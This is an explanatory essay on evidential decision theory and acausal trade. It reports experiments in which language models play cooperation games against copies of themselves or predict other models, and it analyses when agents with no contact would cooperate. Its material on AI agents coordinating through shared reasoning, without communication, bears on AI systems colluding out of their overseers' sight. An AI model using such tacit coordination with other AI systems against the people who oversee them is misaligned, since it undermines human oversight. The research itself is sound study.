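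This suggests that models respond to whether they expect the other player's decision to match theirs, rather than favouring copies of themselves out of anything like family loyalty. Hamilton's rule similarly counts relatedness only because relatives tend to share genes. But Za and colleagues told the models about the correlation, so the result shows how models use such information and leaves open whether that information would be true of a real opponent.

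Telling a model only that it faces itself has much less predictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a two-player, 20-round public goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was then split equally. For each point contributed, the contributor therefore lost 0.2 points and the other player gained 0.8. In a single-round version, a follower of EDT would contribute whenever d exceeded 1/4.

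GPT-4o played against Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played against Qwen3. In half of the games, the researchers told each model that its opponent was another AI agent. In the other half, they falsely told it that its opponent was the same model. They also instructed each model to favour the common good, to favour its own payoff, or neither, and ran 100 games for each combination. In a second study, they reworded the instructions, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for reasons. The table gives the change in average contribution when a model believed it was facing itself:

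| Model | First study, both favour the common good | First study, both selfish | Second study, both favour the common good | Second study, both selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first study, telling models that they faced themselves made selfish ones more generous and public-spirited ones less generous. This effect mostly disappeared in the second study, and for some models it reversed. The first study's wording may be partly responsible, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on the repeated reminders and questioned what they meant. The models could also respond to their opponents' contributions in earlier rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence about reasoning from similarity, though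 they do show that the opponent's name has no fixed effect on a model's choices.

### How much one copy's choice reveals about another's

True copies with identical instructions may still choose differently. A language model normally draws each word at random from a set of probabilities, so two copies can start with the same prompt, reason differently and reach different decisions. If a model cooperates 70% of the time in some situation, two copies will make the same choice 58% of the time. But d is 0 for anyone who already knows the 70% figure, as it is for two tosses of a coin whose bias is known.

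A model deciding what to do usually doesn't know its own rate, so its decision is some evidence about its copies. Suppose it thinks there are two equally likely possibilities:

| Possible cooperation rates | d between two copies |
|---|---|
| 100% or 0% | 1.00 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.64 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.36 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.16 |

In the giving game, a follower of EDT has enough reason to pay in the first three rows but not in the last. A model's choice is therefore better evidence about its copies' choices when the model chooses consistently than when its choices vary. But a model whose training data included accurate reports of its own cooperation rate might already have this information before it chose, and its choice would then provide no new evidence about its copies.

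In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (August 2026) point out that a language model predicts its own future acts together with everything else it will observe. They model an agent that is unsure what its own decision-making algorithm is and infers from experience whether others behave similarly. The agent treats its own deliberation as evidence of how a similar partner will act, so when it decides to cooperate, it expects that partner to cooperate too. In their experiments, agents that planned ahead in this way consistently settled into stable cooperation.

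In the experiments of Meulemans and colleagues, agents could infer similarity from a history of interaction, while the models in *CoopEval*, which always defected, met only once and knew nothing about each other. This difference in information may explain why the findings seem to conflict. A history can provide real evidence of similarity, which an unexplained percentage cannot. It also shows each agent what the other tends to do, and the more an agent learns about that, the less its own next choice adds to its evidence of what the other will do.

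Training can also change how a model reasons about its copies. In 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of itself, reinforcing the runs that scored above their group's average. Runs that defected never scored below that average, and after training the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct decision theory.

### Whether models can predict each other

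The models described so far mostly reasoned from similarity. To use prediction instead, they would have to forecast what particular opponents will do. Recent models almost always defect in single games with strangers, so the accuracy of these forecasts should be compared with that of always predicting defection, rather than with random guessing.

Representing text in similar ways internally seems to help models anticipate each other. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) tested all 276 possible pairings of 23 openly available models, including each model with itself. They measured how similarly the two models in each pair represented the same texts internally. In one game, the first model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and the second tried to guess the word from the hint and the word's first letter.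 The expected number of correct guesses was 66.2% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar one.

The baseline is the least similar pair, so the figure doesn't measure how far the guesses were above chance. It also concerns words, not strategic decisions. The connection was strongest for similarity in the models' early layers, which process the text first, and Potter and colleagues suggest that a shared grasp of words and meanings is what matters. Two models could share this and still weigh the reasons for paying quite differently. More similar pairs also did better in three economic games, but the players in those games saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round.

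Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, had a forecaster predict whether an unfamiliar agent would accept an offer, or what offer it would make next, after seeing a few of that agent's earlier games. They trained the forecaster on 13 leading models with identical instructions and tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition. The students' agents were near-copies in that they all used versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they had different instructions and control programs.

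The forecaster combined the state of the game, the conversation and records of earlier play. It also used a small language model as an "observer". The researchers asked the observer to make the decision that the agent was facing, then ignored its answer and used the internal activity that had produced it. This is a form of partial simulation, and the internal activity turned out to be considerably more useful than the answer. When the forecaster had seen 16 of an agent's games, adding the observer improved its predictions in two ways:

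- For accepting or rejecting an offer, a standard score called AUC rose by about four percentage points. AUC is the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more likely to be accepted than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing would score 50%.
- For the size of the next offer in a bargaining game, the error fell by 14%.

Both improvements are relative to the same forecaster without the observer. That version already used the conversation and the agent's record. The complete forecaster also did better than a leading language model that received the earlier games and predicted the next move directly. So copying a stranger's reasoning improves predictions modestly beyond knowing its habits, and having a powerful model predict the move directly is not the best way to get that improvement.

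Za and colleagues needed even less information to forecast how models would behave. Using observations of a model in five to ten scenarios, their method explained 51% of the variation in its behaviour in new scenarios on average, and 70% at best. This is a substantial improvement on always predicting the model's average behaviour, which explains none of the variation. But the forecasts come from a record of behaviour, so a model's knowledge of its own habits can screen off its choice, as with Neal's table of categories.

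A model also has to act on its predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes a gap between predicting another player's move and responding to it sensibly. The survey also describes a method for closing the gap, Social Chain-of-Thought, in which researchers ask the model to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own. This can help two players coordinate, but it gives a selfish player in the giving game no reason to reward generosity.

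The ability to predict matters most when different models meet. Chan (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings*, treats this ability as a separate question for agents that influence each other without communication or other causal contact. Commenting on experiments with GPT-5, Chan argued that an inclination towards superrational reasoning seems to stop some recent models from defecting against identical copies. But a model that merely expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with a different model that defects, and Chan saw some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this. To avoid it, the model would have to tell which opponents share its reasoning, as Gauthier's constrained maximisers must, but without seeing or talking to them.

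## Agents with no contact who model each other from a distance

Some agents can never interact, for example because they live in galaxies so far apart that no signal will ever pass between them. Each can still work out that agents like the other probably exist, form a rough idea of what they want and how they choose, and do them a favour, expecting that they are doing the same. Writers on decision theory call this *acausal trade*, because neither favour causes the other.

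The introductory essay *Who's afraid of acausal trades* imagines a student of history who learns of a lost civilisation whose people wanted apples in particular places and gave to charity in return. She thinks that a descendant probably survives and would send $50 to her favourite charity, so she puts out an apple. A commenter objects that the descendant presumably checks for the apple, in which case placing it causes the donation in the ordinary way. If he can't check, he must act on a guess about her, and she gets the donation whether or not she puts out an apple, unless his guess depends on what she actually does. As with Ann and Ben, putting out the apple is worthwhile only if d is greater than the cost divided by the benefit.

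### What each side has to get right

Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade* starts from a simple model in which agents sit in separate rooms and each exists only with some probability. An agent can give up some of what it wants in order to provide something that an agent in another room wants. The agents never meet, and they may be unsure of one another's existence and goals.

Put Ann and Ben in two such rooms and let them play the giving game. Ann has to ask whether Ben exists, whether he knows what she values (otherwise his payment may be worthless to her), whether he rewards people he expects to pay, and how well he can forecast her choice. Suppose she is fairly confident on every point. In this table, each row adds one doubt and treats everything below it as certain:

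| Ann's estimate | Factor | d so far | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben exists with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| He knows what she values with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| He rewards expected payers with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| His forecasts are right 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.09 |

Each factor is well above 1/3, but their product is below it, so Ann keeps her money. She may also be wrong about what Ben values, in which case he wouldn't reward her payment. If she has an 80% chance of being right about his values, d falls to 0.24. A comment in *Some doubts about non superintelligent AIs* compares the need for each side to find the other to "a quadratic penalty term".

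Multiplying the factors assumes that the errors are independent. If anyone able to forecast Ann's choice would also know what she values, the second row adds no further doubt, so d is 0.38 and she should pay. With estimates this rough, whether she should pay can depend on how the errors are related.

When agents can choose how much to give, doubt also makes them give less. Armstrong calls this the *double decrease*. In his example, help becomes more expensive as an agent gives more of it, so that giving an amount x costs x²/2. Two agents who are certain of each other's existence each give 1, at a cost of 1/2, and so gain 1/2. If each thinks the other exists only with probability q, each gives q and receives q with probability q. The expected gain is

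q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

Halving q therefore cuts the gain to a quarter. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* finds roughly the same decline when the value of resources grows with their square root. The decline is slower when value grows with their logarithm, because the first resources spent on a neglected goal then do far more good than later ones.

### Many weakly correlated agents

If the probabilities are small, having many agents may help. This is the idea behind *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) bases it on the similarity route. The universe is probably large enough to contain vast numbers of agents who think about such problems much as we do but have different goals. If we serve their goals when we give up little by doing so, that is evidence that some of them are serving ours.

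Oesterheld illustrates this with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose between taking $5 and giving $2 to each of the other 19. If d is the same for every pair, giving is worth 38d − 5 dollars more than taking, so a follower of EDT gives when d exceeds 0.13. With only two players, giving would never be worthwhile. Oesterheld then supposes that 99.99% of the agents in the universe have no correlation with us. If the remaining agents number a billion, and our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

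Large numbers don't settle the matter, however, because they multiply the costs too. Ann's choice is also evidence about distant agents who share her own goals, and whenever they pay, they neglect those goals. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* shows that in a large enough universe, an agent can ignore what she does for herself locally and compare only these two effects. Suppose half of a vast population share Ann's goals and half share Ben's, and that each agent can give up 1 for its own side to give the other side 3. Paying is then better for Ann when

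3 × d(with Ben's side) > d(with her own side).

The number of agents cancels out, and the ratio of the two dependences has to exceed 1/3. If d is 0.9 for agents who share her goals and 0.01 for the others, she has a reason to pay only if the others are more than 30 times as common.

Oesterheld doubts that our choices correlate only with those of near-copies who share our goals, since agents with almost any goals can reason about decisions as we do. He also considers agents who tend to do the opposite of what we do. He measures correlation by the covariance between choices, which is at most 1/4 when each agent chooses between two acts. Among n agents, the average covariance between pairs cannot be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). This limit is close to 0 in a large population, so negative correlation cannot be widespread in the way positive correlation can.

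Not every decision theory supports the idea. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* says that EDT does, but that nobody has formalised FDT clearly enough to say how it applies to near-copies. Followers of CDT have no reason to help agents they cannot affect, and Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) adds that it would be foolish to cooperate with them.

### When knowing more leaves less reason to pay

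A story by Oesterheld suggests that a better model of a distant agent can make cooperation less likely. Its moral is that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". A player in Hofstadter's game takes a card marked "cooperate" to the post office. The postal worker, who has become almost perfect at predicting people's replies, tells him that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. His own choice is now almost no further evidence of theirs, so he changes his card to "defect". The other players have heard similar news and done the same.

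The same thing happens by degrees as Ann's simulation of Ben improves. Suppose they think alike, so that Ben pays with probability 0.8 if she pays and 0.2 if she keeps. Before choosing, she runs a simulation of him that is right with probability r, whatever either of them does. If it shows him paying, Bayes' rule gives

d = 0.8r / (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)) − 0.2r / (0.2r + 0.8(1 − r)).

If it shows him keeping, d comes out the same.

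| Accuracy of Ann's simulation | d once she has seen the result | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −0.89 |

If Ann follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and her simulation of Ben is more than about 87% accurate, she keeps her money even when the simulation shows him paying. The simulation discourages her from paying because it shows her what he will do. Learning how he decides can instead give her more reason to pay, for example if she discovers that he pays anyone he expects to pay, as long as she doesn't then work out what he expects of her.

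Oesterheld's remedy is for the players to commit to cooperating before the postal worker speaks. The postal worker could then no longer talk anyone into defecting, so his predictions would be different. *Updateless* agents follow a decision theory on which they do whatever they would have committed to before the news arrived. An updateless Ann may therefore pay even after seeing what Ben does. But an ordinary follower of EDT who has already seen what Ben does has no reason to become updateless for his sake.

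### The circle of three

Learning another player's choice can also make influence one-way. In Finnveden's circle, Alice has Carol on her right and Bob on her left. Each player learns whether the neighbour on their right paid, then may pay $1 to send that neighbour $10. To start the circle, one player chosen at random instead gets a report decided by a coin toss, so each player's report has a one in three chance of being random.

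Alice therefore has more influence over Bob than over Carol, whose choice she has usually heard about. Only Bob can send money to Alice, so her reason to pay Carol depends on whether doing so makes Bob more likely to pay her.

Since Bob hears what Alice did, some of her influence on him is ordinary cause and effect. Finnveden removes this complication in a second version, where nobody observes or predicts anyone. Each player can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others, or to both. Finnveden stipulates that d is 0.5 for Alice's influence on Bob, Bob's on Carol and Carol's on Alice, and 0 in the other direction.

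| Alice sends $3 to | This is evidence that | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, whom she can influence | Bob sends $3 to Carol | −$1.00 |
| Carol, who can influence her | Bob sends $3 to Alice | 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 |

If Alice helps the person she can influence, Bob probably does the same and helps Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she helps the person who can influence her, Bob probably does the same and helps Alice. EDT therefore favours helping agents who think they can influence you over agents you think you can influence. Finnveden expects this to hold in larger groups, provided the chain of influence forms a loop or goes on forever, because the last agent in a finite chain would have nobody to influence and so no reason to help.

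### Paying for evidence about correlation

Finnveden shows that followers of EDT would pay for some kinds of information about each other, even though news of an act can destroy d. Suppose Ann and Ben can each press a button that reveals whether d between them is 0.5 or 0.1, which they consider equally likely. The average is 0.3, so paying without pressing the button loses 0.10. If they both press it, and pay only when d is 0.5, each gains 0.5 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.25, less the cost of pressing it.

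In the circle, it matters whose influence a player investigates. Suppose each d of 0.5 stands for an even chance of complete influence or none, and Alice can pay $0.10 to find out which.

| Alice's policy | She pays on average | She receives on average | Gain after any cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send to Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.50 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
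| Send only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Checking her own influence is the worst of Alice's three policies, although it seems the natural thing to do. If Bob copies it, he sends Alice nothing whenever he finds that he can't influence Carol. If he copies the last policy instead, he sends Alice money only if she can influence him. She loses nothing by that condition, because in every other case her choice made no difference to him.

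Alice must not count her own decision as evidence here. If she did, Carol's choice could make no difference to that decision, so Carol's influence would always appear to be 0. Finnveden proves that other evidence leaves the expected influence unchanged, as long as nobody predicts anyone and the evidence isn't an effect of Alice's decision. He finds the overall result "quite wild" because it implies that an agent should care about her own influence only to the extent that it is connected with other people's.

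This also affects what a follower of EDT would want from a successor. Suppose Alice can choose the program that will play for her, and her choice is no evidence about Bob or his program. Even if a program she could choose would be strongly correlated with Bob's and would cooperate for that reason, Alice would do better to choose one that always defects. Finnveden suspects that, in general, a follower of EDT wants her successor to help those who could influence her when she chose it.

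### Disagreements that no outcome can settle

The button example works only if there is a correct value for d. If Alice is unsure which algorithm Bob runs, she could learn this from evidence. But Finnveden points out that she might know both her own algorithm and Bob's and still not know how to derive a value for d from them.

Suppose two advisers have studied Ann's and Ben's algorithms, which are too complex for either adviser to run. Both think Ben will pay with probability 0.2 if Ann keeps. The first thinks he will pay with probability 0.7 if she pays, and the second thinks 0.3. The first therefore puts d at 0.5 and tells her to pay, while the second puts it at 0.1 and tells her to keep. If she keeps, Ben's choice can't show which adviser was right, because they disagreed only about what would happen if she paid. Two capable agents could agree on every fact they can check and still disagree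 about d, and each could lose the benefits of cooperation without ever making a prediction that turns out false.

Averaging the two estimates would give d = 0.3, so Ann would keep, but nothing shows that the average is more accurate than either estimate. Comparing the methods behind the estimates is more promising. Both advisers use rules of thumb to guess what complex programs will do, and they can test these rules on many other programs whose outputs they can check. They could also pool their rules from the start and give more weight to those that predict well, as logical induction does. This assumes that rules that predict real outputs well are also reliable about cases that never arise, which nobody can check.

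Ann could instead occasionally pay at random and see what happens. This costs money and may disrupt cooperation that already works. It may also mislead her, since a payment triggered by a random device is no evidence about someone who only shares her reasoning. Distant agents never see each other's response, so they would have to run such experiments on nearby agents and extrapolate.

Some disagreements do less harm. In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice thinks a test has a 10% chance of showing strong correlation, and Bob thinks it has a 50% chance. If the test takes few enough resources, both will run it and cooperate if the result is positive. They can do this because they agree on what the result would mean, whereas the two advisers do not.

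### Arguments instead of nested simulations

Stories about acausal trade often describe two civilisations that endlessly simulate each other, including each other's simulations. The researcher Andrew Critch argues that this is an inefficient way to reach agreement. Agents could avoid the regress by writing out arguments about each other instead, as the programs that searched for proofs did. He recommends *Payor's lemma*, which has a shorter proof than Löb's theorem.

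Let S be the statement "if there is a proof that everyone pays, then everyone pays", and suppose each agent pays if it can prove S.

1. If everyone pays, S is true automatically.
2. So anyone who had a proof that everyone pays could extend it into a proof of S.
3. By their rule, all the agents would then pay.
4. It follows that if there is a proof that everyone pays, everyone pays. This is S itself, so the agents have now proved S.
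5. They therefore pay.

Critch also thinks an agent should ask what a great many agents would accept, rather than bargain with one imagined partner at a time. He expects the answer to include simple norms, such as getting someone's consent before entering their territory. He compares this approach to moral philosophy, in which people have long asked what anyone who thought about the matter would endorse.

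The argument addresses the amount of computation needed, but it leaves much of the uncertainty. The proof works only if the agents know that they all follow the rule. Ann can prove how agents with that rule would treat each other, but she cannot prove that Ben exists or that he is one of them. In the earlier example, those two doubts alone reduce d to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Looking for widely shared norms mainly reduces her uncertainty about what Ben values, since she no longer has to guess his particular tastes.

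### Objections from the number of possible agents

One objection is that in a large enough universe, every possible response to Ann's act happens somewhere. For each Ben who rewards her, there is a near-copy who does not, so any deal she imagines is an illusion. But d depends on how common each response is. If 70% of the agents like Ben pay when Ann pays, and 30% pay when she keeps, d is 0.4, even though both responses occur in either case. Such percentages are harder to define in an infinite universe, and Armstrong sets infinite cases aside for this reason.

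Ann must also be able to estimate the proportions. A critic in *Help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work* says she can't know how many agents there are or what share of them would trade. Someone replies that she doesn't need certainty, and that an advanced civilisation could survey the technological species within its reach and extrapolate. This would be reasonable for a civilisation that had found many such species, but humans know of only their own.

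Commenters on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* raise a related worry, familiar from Pascal's wager, that for every partner who wants an apple in a certain place, there may be another who wants no apple there. These opposing partners cancel out completely only if they are equally common and respond equally strongly. Suppose d is 0.8 for partners who want Ann's payment and −0.8 for those who object to it. If 60% want it, the overall d is 0.16, which is less than half of what the giving game requires.

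In the discussion of *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, a critic argues that there are too many civilisations for any one to simulate them all. A civilisation could simulate only a sample and base its generosity towards the others on statistics. The others would then have an incentive to free-ride, and trade might break down. The reply is that if each civilisation simulates a million others, each has a million simulators on average, however many civilisations there are. Each civilisation could then choose to help only those it had simulated and seen being generous.

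The giving game shows how much of the help must depend on simulation to deter free-riding. Suppose a fraction f of the 3 that Ann receives comes from civilisations that have simulated her and would stop helping if the simulated Ann kept her money. The rest comes from civilisations that rely on statistics. Keeping her money saves Ann 1 and loses her 3f, so she gains by free-riding when f is below 1/3. The reply describes a world in which f is 1, but its author leaves open whether civilisations could get there. The simulations would also use up some of what the civilisations gained.

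### Whether a small model can bind a large agent

Ann's model of Ben is much simpler than Ben, and he doesn't have to act as it predicts. He may realise that distant agents probably think him generous, and keep his money anyway. The usual reply is that a good model would have predicted this, so Ann would have kept her money too. But the model would then have to reproduce all of Ben's reasoning, and a rough model built without any contact is likely to leave out the last steps.

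Both agents might find it easier to adopt the same small rule and let it decide part of what they do. Ann could then understand the rule completely while knowing little else about Ben. *Anthropic decision theory* describes an extreme version, a mystical brand that compels everyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. Armstrong says no such brands exist, but people who can bind themselves to a course of action could achieve the same result. He also notes that bearers of one brand need not cooperate with bearers of another, otherwise identical brand.

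So Ben must have bound himself to the same rule as Ann, and d is the probability that he has. With ten equally obvious rules to choose from, d is at most 0.1, so Ann should keep her money.

Agents are more likely to settle on the same rule if one stands out. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests the *Nash bargaining solution*, which picks the outcome with the largest product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In the giving game, both players pay in that outcome. With more players, some can occasionally do better by making a separate agreement among themselves. In those cases, even a rule that stands out may not attract everyone.
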